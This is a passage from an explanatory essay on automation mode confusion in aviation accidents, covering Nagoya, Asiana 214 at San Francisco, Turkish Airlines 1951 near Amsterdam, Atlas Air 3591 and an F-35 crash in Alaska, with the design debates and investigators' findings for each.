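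It is harder to say what the captain thought the mode was doing to the trim, because he may not have known that the autopilots were on. The recording contains no clear announcement that they had been engaged, and the commission could not determine who engaged them. The BEA argued that the first officer did so without telling the captain, who two seconds later told him to watch outside and then to push down. That seems the best explanation of the captain's orders. He would have known that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but not that the autopilots were carrying out the go-around. With the autopilots off, the mode sets the thrust and displays guidance for the pilot to follow, and pushing the column does not make the stabilizer move the other way.

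The commission also considered the possibility that he knew the autopilots were engaged but thought a pilot could safely overpower them. He might have got this idea from flying Boeing 747s, or from the A300 itself, which lets pilots help the autopilot onto the glide path by pressing on the controls. This would still be mode confusion, because he would have been wrong about how the aircraft would respond to a push. But he would have read the display correctly, so a larger or brighter GO AROUND sign would not have given him any new information.

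### Three earlier incidents

Crews had already got into the same fight with Airbus autopilots at least three times, and the Japanese report describes each case.

On 1 March 1985, an A300-600 levelled off at 4,200 feet under autopilot. The crew wanted to keep descending and evidently thought the autopilot was off, so they pushed the control column forward, and the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer fully nose-up. When they later added power, the nose rose to 24 degrees. The autopilot then changed mode and trimmed the stabilizer back toward nose-down, which lowered the nose. A few seconds later the captain took over and trimmed manually, which disconnected the autopilot.

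At Helsinki on 9 January 1989, the captain of an older A300 accidentally triggered the go levers at 860 feet. He kept pushing the control column forward to spare the passengers an unpleasant pull-up. The autopilot then disconnected, possibly by his own action, but both pilots remained convinced that it was engaged. When they decided to go around, the nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed dropped to 94 knots before they trimmed the aircraft back by hand.

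The most extreme case involved an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug at Moscow on 11 February 1991. The controller ordered a go-around, and the crew deliberately selected go-around mode. The lightly loaded aircraft climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the control column forward to reduce the climb, but the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-up in response. At about 1,500 feet the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for capturing the selected altitude, in which a push on the column does disconnect it. The crew were still pushing, so the autopilot disconnected with the stabilizer 12 degrees nose-up, while they believed it was still engaged.

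The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed four times, reaching 11,755 feet on the last climb. The crew recovered after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim. All 109 people on board were unhurt.

### The modification that was only recommended

After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed the change that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot, and the French authorities approved it in 1988. The change did not cover go-around mode, in which the Helsinki and Moscow crews got into difficulty. On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin, a notice to airlines about a modification, that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet.

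The Nagoya aircraft had the first change but not the second. The commission concluded that the second change would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the dangerous trim. This conclusion is convincing because the first officer was pushing hard at about 1,000 feet, and the stabilizer was near its limit before the aircraft descended below 800 feet.

Airbus had classed the bulletin as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines therefore decided it was not urgent and planned to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. The airline had sent eight of these computers for repair in 1992, but it sent none between the bulletin and the crash. After the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered the modifications, and the airline finished them in about four months.

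According to the BEA, Airbus and the French authorities had several reasons for not making the change compulsory. The Finnish and German investigators of the 1989 and 1991 incidents had attributed them to how the crews operated the aircraft, and neither group had asked for a redesign of the autopilot. Each incident also involved unusual circumstances. The captain at Helsinki was ill, and the Interflug pilots had previously flown Soviet Ilyushins, which had at least four crew members. Airbus had added a warning to the manual and an exercise to its training course. In every case, the crew had regained control of the aircraft using basic flying techniques.

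The last reason is the weakest, because recoveries at heights a landing aircraft does not have are poor evidence that the next crew will recover. The Interflug crew recovered at 8,715 feet, partly by accident, while the Nagoya aircraft never got above 1,730 feet.

The evidence on training is mixed too. The first officer's training record from 1992 has a mark beside an exercise on misusing the autopilot in go-around, and the BEA treated this as proof that he had seen the effect. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not find out how the instructor had taught the exercise. The captain had trained in Thailand on a different simulator, with a checklist that omitted the exercise. People involved in the investigation reported that this simulator did not reproduce the effect.

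### Criticism of the crew and of the design

The commission listed twelve factors, divided about evenly between the people flying the aircraft and the people who built and regulated it. It faulted the captain for taking over late, 58 seconds after the go lever was triggered, and for not checking whether the mode had changed after he ordered the change. The first officer did not report how heavy the control column was until 8:14:51. By then he had been obeying many instructions, which the commission thought had left him little room to act on his own.

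The BEA was harsher on the crew. Every pilot learns to disconnect an autopilot that does something unexpected and to trim away a heavy load on the column, and the BEA thought both pilots had time to do so. This view has some merit. The trim switch worked again once the autopilots were off, yet the stabilizer stayed at 12.3 degrees for another 22 seconds, and the captain then used the switch only in short bursts. However, the first officer had already tried that switch three times with no result and may well have concluded that it would not help.

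The aircraft also gave the pilots little indication of the trim. Two wheels beside the centre pedestal turned as the stabilizer moved, but it was night and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally designed a sound, the "whooler", for stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. After the British aviation authority complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings, Airbus silenced it whenever an autopilot was flying the aircraft. Pilots most need the sound then, because they are not moving the trim themselves.

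The manual was little better, since it described overpowering the autopilot as a protection against a malfunction but also warned pilots that working against it could be hazardous. A pilot who suspected a malfunction could take the first passage as permission to overpower the autopilot. The BEA replied that the documents were perfectly clear and asked the commission to stop describing the system as complicated.

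The criticisms of the crew are mostly fair, but they do not explain why four crews in nine years pushed against the same kind of autopilot. Pilots naturally push when the nose is too high. With this design, pushing made the nose rise further, and in go-around mode no amount of force would switch the autopilot off.

### The redesign

In August 1994 France ordered airlines to make the modification within 24 months. The FAA allowed 60 days from November, and in December Airbus changed its own bulletin to "Mandatory". With the modification, the autopilot disconnects before it has moved the stabilizer far out of position, even if the pilot is entirely wrong about the mode.

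It left a gap below 400 feet, where a pilot who held the nose down during a low go-around could still put the aircraft badly out of trim. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation board, wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any height and in any mode, and wanted a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moved. The French agreed to close the gap below 400 feet but opposed another alarm, arguing that too many alarms are dangerous.

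An incident at Paris Orly in September 1994 showed a limit of the repair, since pushing the column could not disconnect an autopilot that was not engaged. An A310 exceeded its flap speed limit by two knots, and the autoflight system automatically changed mode and began adding thrust. The crew did not recognise the change. The pilot, flying by hand, manually trimmed the aircraft nose-up while pushing the column forward, and the nose rose to 59 degrees. The aircraft stalled, and the crew recovered at 830 feet.

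### Atlas Air 3591

Go-around mode came on by accident again on 23 February 2019, in Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 freighter descending towards Houston. The aircraft crashed into Trinity Bay about half a minute later, killing all three people on board. US investigators concluded that the first officer, who was flying, had probably brushed the go-around switch with his wrist or watch while holding the speedbrake lever. The aircraft was at about 6,000 feet and not yet close to landing, and neither pilot realised that the mode had changed.

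At Nagoya the autopilot had trimmed the aircraft nose-up against the pilot. The Atlas Air first officer overpowered his autopilot and pushed the aircraft into a steep dive. In cloud, a sudden acceleration can feel like the nose pitching up, and he called out that they were stalling when they were not. The investigators attributed his push to this disorientation. If the captain had called out "go-around" in the first few seconds, the first officer might have understood the surge of thrust, so the unnoticed mode change probably started the accident. The Airbus modification would not have prevented it, because the first officer himself was pushing the nose down.

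## The San Francisco crash of 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died, and 49 suffered serious injuries. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control the engines, left the levers at idle for more than a minute while the crew thought it was holding their speed. Unlike the autopilot at Nagoya, the automation did not work against the pilots.

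The pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had believed. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Albright's *Case Study* reprints long extracts from it and adds his comments as a pilot.

### Speed mode, flight level change and HOLD

An aircraft's speed depends on both thrust and pitch. Raising the nose slows the aircraft if thrust stays the same, and adding thrust speeds it up if the flight path stays the same. The 777's automation can control speed by either method. The autothrottle controls speed only in speed mode, in which it moves the thrust levers to hold the speed the pilot has selected.

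Flight level change is a mode for moving to a new altitude. The autopilot holds the selected speed by pitching the nose, while the autothrottle sets the thrust for a climb or a descent. The aircraft climbs if the selected altitude is above it, but if the altitude is below, the engines go to idle and the aircraft descends, much as the A320 at Bangalore did in OPEN DESCENT.

In HOLD, the autothrottle cuts power to the motors that move the thrust levers, which then stay where they are until the pilot moves them. During flight level change, the autothrottle enters HOLD when the levers reach idle in a descent or when the pilot overrides them by hand. Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator for the crash, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing wanted pilots to be able to adjust the thrust briefly without disengaging the autothrottle, which older models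 required.

HOLD is usually harmless in a descent because the autopilot controls the speed. Flight 214 was already in HOLD at 6,300 feet, when the controller cleared it for the approach, and nothing went wrong. But if the pilot disconnects the autopilot and raises or lowers the nose to follow a path down to the runway, no automatic system controls the speed.

The 777 has a low-speed protection that pilots call "wake-up". If the speed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself. With the flaps set for landing, the threshold is 8 knots below the reference landing speed. That speed was 132 knots on this flight, so the autothrottle would have engaged at 124 knots, but wake-up does not work in HOLD.

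### From 172 knots to 103

The pilot flying was a trainee captain with 9,684 flight hours, but only about 33 in a 777. His instructor was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The glide path beam was out of service, so the pilots had to judge their height by eye, helped by a row of four lights beside the runway. Two white and two red lights mean the aircraft is on the right path, more white means it is too high, and more red means it is too low.

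The crew had let the aircraft get too high after a controller asked them to keep their speed at 180 knots until five miles out. The trainee then set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, the normal preparation for a possible go-around. Less than a minute later he selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. Because 3,000 feet was well above the aircraft, the system began a climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the autothrottle went into HOLD.

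The table follows the NTSB's data. The figures for 11:26:33 are interpolations between neighbouring readings.

| Time (a.m.) | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Selected speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:25:55 | 2,085 | 174 | 172 | The aircraft is five nautical miles from the runway and about 400 feet too high. |
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 | 172 | 152 | The trainee selects flight level change. The levers move forward and the nose starts to rise. |
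| 11:26:29 | 1,500 | 169 | 152 | The trainee disconnects the autopilot. |
| 11:26:33 | 1,400 | 167 | 152 | The levers reach idle and the autothrottle changes to HOLD. |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 | 165 | 137 | The trainee selects the final approach speed. |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 | 151 | 137 | The aircraft is still 243 feet too high and is descending at 1,500 feet a minute. |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | 137 | The speed is right and the height nearly so, but the engines are still at idle. |
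| 11:27:24 | 331 | 130 | 137 | The aircraft is now slightly too low. |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | 137 | All four lights beside the runway are red. |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | 137 | A low-speed caution sounds. |
| 11:27:43 | 90 | 110 | 137 | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward. |
| 11:27:47 | 39 | 103 | 137 | The speed reaches its minimum, and the control column shakes to warn of a stall. |
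| 11:27:50 | Seawall | 106 | 137 | The aircraft hits the seawall. |

The instructor recalled noticing the low speed at about 200 feet, 18 seconds before impact. Testing showed that the aircraft would probably have avoided hitting the ground if the crew had started a go-around 11 seconds before impact. He therefore had about seven seconds to act after noticing the low speed, but he did not push the thrust levers forward until seven seconds before impact.

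The speed fell through the 124-knot threshold about 20 seconds before impact. If wake-up had worked in HOLD, the autothrottle would have started adding thrust about eight seconds before the last point at which a go-around would probably have succeeded. That would probably have been early enough, although wake-up is designed only to restore the selected speed.

The crew also came close to leaving HOLD by accident. Each pilot's display has a flight director, a set of bars showing how to pitch and bank the aircraft. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. Both pilots told investigators that the instructor had followed this practice,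 but the recorded data showed that his flight director stayed on. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides for the board's meeting on the crash, Boeing's manuals did not mention the reset.

### What the crew believed about the autothrottle

HOLD appeared at the top of the trainee's and instructor's main displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. None of the three pilots remembered seeing the change to HOLD. The NTSB considered this unsurprising because research had shown that pilots often miss unexpected mode changes. Asiana's procedures required the trainee to announce that he was selecting flight level change, but he did not, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

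The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again after a pilot moved the levers by hand and let go. He could not remember pressing the flight level change button, but he did not think it mattered whether he had, because he was flying by hand and the autothrottle was "always working". He also expected the autothrottle to apply go-around thrust at the minimum speed, like a protection on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain. He admitted that he was not confident he understood the 777's automation. FlightGlobal reported that he was "astonished" when the autothrottle did not hold the speed.

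The pilot seems to have been wrong about the automation twice within ten seconds. He first expected flight level change to take the aircraft down, apparently because he had forgotten the 3,000 feet he had just set. He noticed the problem when the aircraft climbed, and he stopped the climb almost at once. In doing so, he pulled back the thrust levers, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, and he did not discover this second mistake until the aircraft was very low.

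Pulling the levers back was a mode error. In speed mode, the autothrottle would have moved them forward again when the aircraft slowed to the selected speed, but after flight level change had been selected, it left them at idle. As at Nagoya, a more noticeable mode indication might not have helped much, because the trainee thought the autothrottle protected the speed in every mode.

Several people who had no part in the crash, and so had less reason than the pilots to blame the aircraft, had similar misunderstandings. The NTSB asked four Asiana instructors what the autothrottle would do after a pilot selected flight level change in this situation and pulled the levers back. Two correctly answered that it would go into HOLD, one thought it would stay in speed mode, and one did not know. A contractor who had trained Asiana pilots in the simulator since 2006 said he learned that HOLD had no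 low-speed protection only when Boeing updated the manual in 2012.

An Asiana ground instructor knew about the problem because the autothrottle had failed to wake up on his own flights. He told investigators that he had warned his students about it, including the trainee captain. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), an article based largely on a presentation by two NTSB investigators, reports that the instructor called it an "anomaly" and that Asiana neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. The trainee had apparently heard about the problem at least once, but the airline's training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise on wake-up showed the protection working without showing when it would not.

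### Warnings from the Boeing 787

Regulators had encountered essentially the same autothrottle logic on the Boeing 787 in 2010. FAA pilot Eugene Arnold was using flight level change on a test flight when he had to manoeuvre to avoid other traffic, and the autothrottle went into HOLD. He noticed that the speed was falling and let it fall further because he expected the autothrottle to re-engage, but he eventually had to add thrust himself. Arnold, who had about 500 hours on the 777, later described the logic to investigators as "a less-than-desirable feature", Lincoln Daily News reported.

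The European Aviation Safety Agency raised a similar concern after its own 787 flights in 2011. It called the missing protection an "inconsistency" and warned that inconsistent automation had often contributed to accidents. Boeing kept the design. According to Aviation Week's *777 Autothrottle Design Highlighted in Asiana Crash*, the FAA eventually decided the logic was not a safety issue, and an explanation of HOLD was added to the 787's flight manual.

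Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member who dissented in part from the report, complained that nothing had been done for the 777. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the simulator instructor's memory that the 777 manual was updated in 2012. Boeing said the same basic information had been in the 777 manuals for 15 years. Even so, the NTSB found the documentation inadequate, and the instructors' answers suggest that the information was not reaching pilots reliably.

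### Boeing's defence

Bob Myers, Boeing's chief engineer for flight decks, told the NTSB that the company had considered having the autothrottle reactivate automatically from HOLD. Boeing rejected this as more confusing, because the aircraft would have changed mode without the pilots' authorisation and the autopilot and autothrottle would both have been controlling the speed.

This is a serious argument, since an indirect mode change can also cause confusion, as it did at Bangalore. But Boeing already accepted an unauthorised change in most other modes, where the autothrottle wakes up at low speed. The worry about two systems controlling the speed is also much weaker once the pilot has disconnected the autopilot, as happened at San Francisco. Boeing could perhaps have kept HOLD as it was with the autopilot on and allowed wake-up with it off.

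Boeing also pointed to the design's record, which its retired chief test pilot, John Cashman, put at 210 million flight hours. The company knew of no incidents in service on its other aircraft, and no airline had asked for a change. This record shows that crashes caused by the logic are rare, but it is much weaker evidence that pilots understand the logic. A pilot who notices the falling speed and pushes the levers forward has no accident to report, and the Asiana instructor's experiences never reached Boeing. Aviation Week found that some in the industry already called the problem the FLCH "trap", after Boeing's abbreviation for flight level change, but Boeing said it had never heard the expression.

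### Was it a failure to monitor airspeed?

Boeing blamed the accident solely on the crew and said they would have avoided it by abandoning the landing (Claims Journal, 2014). Asiana accepted that its pilots had failed to maintain airspeed but also blamed the autothrottle logic and what it called an inadequate warning (AIN, *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design*, 2014).

Critics can fault the crew regardless of the autothrottle's mode. The day was sunny, the runway was in full view, and both pilots had an airspeed display in front of them. Nobody advanced the thrust levers until 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots. Cox found the misunderstanding of the autothrottle easier to explain than three pilots' failure to act in that time. He wrote that they would have landed safely if they had set normal approach thrust at 500 feet.

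The pilots had also continued the approach despite a clear reason to go around. At 500 feet the engines were turning at about 24 per cent of their reference speed instead of the normal 56, and the aircraft was descending faster than Asiana's rules allowed. The observer had already called out the high descent rate three times. NTSB staff counted 20 or 30 errors in the last 14 miles, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. Continuing was not unusual, though, since industry statistics showed that crews continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to landing.

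The mode confusion also helps to explain the poor monitoring. William Bramble, the NTSB's senior human performance investigator, argued that the crew's trust in the autothrottle affected where they looked. People check an automated value less often when their manual work increases, and this crew was busy. The trainee was watching the lights because he was afraid that four reds would make him fail his training flight. He had not trimmed the aircraft, so he was already pulling on the column with 15 to 20 pounds of force and was less likely to notice the few extra pounds needed as the speed fell. Both pilots were also tired from flying through the night, Korean time.

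Bramble's explanation does not cover the 11 seconds between the instructor noticing the low speed and pushing the levers. By then he suspected the autothrottle was not working. The NTSB attributed the delay to surprise, poor communication and confusion over roles, since each pilot may have thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around.

The monitoring argument is correct that watching the airspeed would have saved the aircraft in any mode. But the same inattentive crew would probably also have landed safely with the autothrottle in speed mode, because at 500 feet they were at the right speed and almost on the right path, and the autothrottle would have added thrust as the aircraft slowed. Boeing's position is therefore weakest on wake-up. This protection is useful mainly when a crew has stopped watching the speed, so that failure is a poor reason for leaving it out.

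### The NTSB's verdict and the changes

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by four crew failures: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not monitor the airspeed adequately and began the go-around too late. It also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, contributed to the crash by making a mode error more likely. Other contributing factors were fatigue, poor supervision by the instructor and the trainee's limited preparation for visual approaches.

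The NTSB made 27 recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA called for better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also proposed a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, which would help manufacturers design more intuitive automation. The NTSB asked Boeing to state in its manual that turning off both flight directors while the autopilot is off puts the autothrottle in speed mode.

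The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop requirements for a low-speed alert suited to the phase of flight. Boeing had designed the existing alert to prevent stalls in cruise, and at San Francisco it sounded only 11 seconds before impact. Near the ground, an alert might need to account for the aircraft's height and engine response time as well as its speed. Like the Airbus modification after Nagoya, such an alert would not depend on the crew knowing which mode the automation was in.

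The NTSB asked Asiana to make sure pilots announced their mode selections, supervise new instructors more closely and let pilots fly by hand more often. The airline had previously encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible. It later added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

The response to the 777 recommendations seems to have been slower. In August 2016, MickG0105 (2016) wrote on a pilots' forum, in *Emirates B777 gear collapse @ DXB?*, that the NTSB still rated both Boeing's and the FAA's responses as unacceptable. A forum post is weak evidence, but this one quotes an NTSB concern from December 2014 that the FAA would delay the training improvements and draw lessons from only one airline.

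## Two mode changes set off by false sensor readings

On Asiana 214, the autothrottle received accurate data and followed rules that the crew misunderstood. In two other accidents, false sensor readings put the automation into a mode meant for a different situation. Near Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 reduced thrust as if the wheels were about to touch the runway. In Alaska in 2025, a US Air Force F-35 fighter became uncontrollable in flight because its computers applied the rules for an aircraft on the ground.

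### A height of minus eight feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying, the captain was instructing him, and a third pilot sat behind them to catch anything they missed. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

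A radio altimeter measures height by timing a radio signal to the ground and back. The aircraft had two, and the autothrottle used the left one unless it signalled a fault. The left altimeter began giving wrong heights shortly after take-off, and during the approach it read -8 feet. It marked at least some of these readings as normal, so the autothrottle accepted them.

Investigators never established why the altimeter failed. One possible cause was direct coupling, in which the signal passes straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one, so the measured travel time is close to zero. The Dutch Safety Board reported a test in which weaker insulation between two antennas produced a reading of -8 feet, also marked as normal. But the surviving parts of the aircraft's own system worked properly afterwards.

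The autothrottle mode involved, "retard flare", brings the thrust levers to idle just before touchdown. It starts when all of these conditions hold:

- the radio height is below 27 feet
- the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one

The false reading met the height condition for retard flare at 2,000 feet, and the crew met the flap condition during normal preparations for landing. Retard flare still could not start because the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. The crew then selected vertical speed mode to begin the descent. The autothrottle would normally have controlled the speed in that mode, but ending the altitude hold allowed retard flare to start, and the levers moved to idle. The button otherwise did what the crew wanted, but pressing it also caused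 an indirect mode change.

The autopilot took its height from the right altimeter, which was accurate, so it kept following the glide path and raised the nose as the speed fell. It was still flying an approach while the autothrottle was finishing a landing.

### Why idle thrust looked normal

"RETARD" replaced "MCP SPD", the label for holding the selected speed, at the top of both pilots' main displays. The new label was correct, and it was visible for well over a minute before anything else looked wrong. Turkish Airlines' manual instructed pilots to call out such changes, but nobody on flight 1951 called this one out. In practice, some of the airline's 737 pilots called out mode changes and others only checked them silently.

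The approach itself hid the change. Controllers had lined the aircraft up only 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, still at 2,000 feet, which put it about 170 feet above the glide path. It had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time, so the crew would have expected idle thrust anyway. The other signs came late, counted here from the start of the descent:

- At about 60 seconds, the crew extended the flaps fully. Thrust should have risen shortly afterwards to keep the aircraft on the glide path, but the levers stayed at idle.
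- At about 75 seconds, at a height of 750 feet, the speed fell below the selected 144 knots.
- At about 85 seconds, the nose was rising higher than is usual on an approach.
- At about 90 seconds, the box around the airspeed turned amber and began to flash.
- At about 100 seconds, at 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn of a stall.

For most of this time the levers were where they should have been, although for the wrong reason, so the crew could not detect the problem from the thrust until the levers failed to move forward. The Dutch Safety Board considered such an absence of change very difficult to notice, and the Strasbourg investigators had made a similar point.

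Two earlier flights by the same aircraft support this explanation. On 24 February, the day before the crash, the left altimeter failed in the same way on an approach to Damascus. The aircraft was flying at 209 knots and the crew had selected 155, so idle thrust again looked normal. The speed fell 16 knots below the selected value before the levers moved forward, and retard flare had been active for 94 seconds by the time the crew switched off the autothrottle. They later switched it back on, and after ten seconds it returned to retard flare, which suggests they had not understood the cause.

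On 23 February, at London Heathrow, the fault appeared at 500 feet with both autopilots engaged. The autopilots disconnected, and the crew switched off the autothrottle after four seconds. The Heathrow crew had an obvious sign of trouble, and idle thrust would normally look wrong at that point in the approach. That probably explains the difference better than the pilots' relative skill does.

The Dutch Safety Board also learned of four incidents on other 737s in which the pilots took over within ten seconds and the airspeed fell no more than 4 knots below the selected speed. All four happened between April and September 2009, after Boeing had told every 737 operator about the Amsterdam crash. The pilots may have been watching for the problem, so these incidents are weaker evidence that crews can be relied on to notice it.

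The masking does not explain why the crew did not correct the low speed in the last 24 seconds before the stall warning, when both main displays showed that the aircraft was too slow. The crew were still working through the landing checklist, although the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet if the checklist was unfinished. They spent several seconds trying to arm the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft after landing. An amber light indicated a problem with the brakes, but it was on because the two altimeters disagreed, so the faulty altimeter helped to distract the crew as well as affecting the thrust.

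When the captain called out 500 feet, the altitude was on the right-hand side of his display, and the speed, about 125 knots, was directly across from it on the left. A few seconds later he asked the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew, which left nobody watching the speed.

### The autothrottle pulled the levers back

The first officer reacted to the stall warning almost at once, pushing the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain called "I have" and took control, and the first officer apparently let go. The autothrottle, still in retard flare mode, pulled the levers back to idle in about a second.

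Letting go of the thrust levers was a mode error. In the autothrottle's normal approach mode, a pilot can adjust the levers by hand, and the autothrottle would also have been adding thrust because the speed was so low. In retard flare mode, a pilot has to keep pushing the levers forward or disconnect the autothrottle to maintain thrust.

One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle about three seconds after the warning, but the levers stayed at idle for several more seconds. The mode was no longer contributing to the delay, and the captain was busy getting the nose down. He selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft was already stalled about 350 feet above the ground. Recovering from the stall would have taken 500 to 800 feet. In simulator tests, pilots saved the aircraft if they applied full thrust as soon as the warning began.

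### What the crew and Boeing knew about the altimeter

The crew knew that the altimeter was faulty. Its false readings had repeatedly set off a warning that the landing gear was not down, and during the descent the captain remarked, "Radio altimeter." AeroSafety World (2010) noted that Turkish Airlines trains its pilots to use both autopilots for this type of approach. The left one would not engage, partly because of the false height reading. Less than half a minute after the descent began, the safety pilot said that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain acknowledged it. The thrust levers were at idle by then, but nobody seems to have connected this to the altimeter failure.

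No pilot's manual or training course explained that the autothrottle used the left altimeter. Boeing's documents gave the impression that the equipment on the first officer's side was what mattered when his autopilot was engaged. Since 2004 a separate Boeing guide had warned against using the associated autothrottle for an approach if an altimeter was not working before departure, but pilots had no reason to consult this guide in flight, and their in-flight handbook did not include the warning.

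Boeing argued that an in-flight checklist has to start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this failure triggered no fault message. That is a fair objection to a checklist, but Boeing could still have told pilots that a faulty left altimeter might close the throttles. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have done so in 2004, for example in an operations bulletin.

Boeing had discussed the problem that year, after retard flare had started at 2,100 feet on one flight and 1,200 feet on another. It concluded that this was not a safety problem, because pilots had enough warnings to recover and the fault was unlikely to occur below 500 feet. Boeing's yearly figures list seven reported activations caused by false heights up to the end of 2008, in about 44 million flight hours, or one per six million hours.

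The real rate must have been much higher. Recorded data from the accident aircraft contained 148 cases of false heights in 1,143 flights, but its pilots had reported only a few. Its crews also did not report the activations at Heathrow and Damascus, both in the two days before the crash. The Dutch Safety Board added that dividing by all flight hours understates a danger that exists only during the approach. Boeing's reliance on pilots to recover has the same weakness as Airbus's reasoning before Nagoya.

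### The F-35 at Eielson

On 28 January 2025, the nose landing gear of an F-35A on a training mission from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska failed to retract properly because water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid and frozen. According to The Aviationist's *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash* (2025), the Air Force released the accident investigation board's report that August.

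The nose wheel was off-centre, so the aircraft could have rolled over or left the runway on landing. The pilot worked through several checklists and had a long conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. They hoped a touch-and-go, in which the aircraft touches the runway briefly and takes off again, would straighten the wheel. The pilot tried this at 12:18 p.m. without success, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska*. The people on the call then suggested a second, faster attempt, which the pilot made at 12:48.

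An aircraft's weight compresses its landing gear struts on the ground, and the struts extend again after take-off. The F-35's weight-on-wheels sensors use this difference to detect whether the aircraft is on the ground. By the second attempt, ice was keeping the nose gear and the right main gear from extending fully, and some sensor readings had become misleading.

According to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, the main struts did not fully extend after the second touch-and-go, and every valid sensor indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft switched to its "on ground" flight control law while it was in the air and became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected successfully. A flight control law is a set of rules for turning the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, so it is a mode in the same sense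 as an autopilot mode.

Guidance already existed on how cold weather could cause faults in these sensors, and the accident board said it could have changed the advice given on the call. This is plausible, because anyone who knew ice could produce a false "on ground" reading had a strong reason not to compress the struts again. But the board's view may reflect some hindsight, since the engineers were trying to straighten a nose wheel, and guidance about sensors would not have been an obvious place to look.

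### Who could have seen the changes coming

At Amsterdam, both main displays correctly showed the active mode for about 100 seconds before the stall warning. The pilots could have overridden it at any time by holding the thrust levers forward, disconnecting the autothrottle or starting a go-around, but nothing prompted them to check the mode until the speed fell too low.

For the F-35 pilot, by contrast, even a perfect display would probably have been useless once the flight control law had changed, because the aircraft was already uncontrollable. The useful evidence came earlier, in the half hour between the two touch-and-goes, and no one person had all of it. The pilot knew about the gear, the sensors were starting to give false readings, and the guidance was available on the ground. The engineers were in the best position to put these together, if they could see the sensor readings.

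### Is it still mode confusion?

The term "mode confusion" still seems to fit this accident, although the sensor failed first and the term can sound as if it blames the pilots for that failure. The autothrottle was using a false height for the aircraft. The pilots could see their true altitude but seem to have misunderstood what the autothrottle was doing. They selected 144 knots and left the levers alone, which makes sense only if they expected the autothrottle to hold that speed.

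Flight 1951 also passes the test of whether knowing the mode would have changed what the operators did. If someone had told the pilots that the autothrottle was in retard flare, its landing mode, and would keep the engines at idle, they would surely have intervened, even without knowing anything about the altimeter. The autothrottle entered that mode because of an equipment failure and stayed in it so long because of mode confusion.

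The name "mode confusion" fits the F-35 crash at Eielson much less well, and the crash is better described as a sensor failure that people might have foreseen. Telling the pilot about the mode after it changed would have been too late, but warning the people on the call that another touch-and-go might trigger the change could have prevented the crash. Their mode awareness was incomplete, but they were apparently right about which mode was active before the second attempt.

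The two accidents also require different fixes. From 2006, new 737s had software that blocked retard flare if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. It could not run on about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and the Dutch Safety Board found in tests that it did not always work. Still, comparing the altimeters made sense when only one was wrong. On the F-35, the same ice problem affected the sensors on both main struts, so they all gave the same false reading. Detecting that would have required a different kind of measurement, such as whether the aircraft was climbing.

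## What pilots notice in simulators and report in surveys

In the Amsterdam crash, nobody called out "RETARD", although both pilots' main displays showed it. One crash cannot show whether that was unusual. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to find out by putting airline pilots in simulators, making the automation do something unexpected and recording how the pilots respond. They have also asked pilots what happens on ordinary flights.

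### What pilots know about their modes

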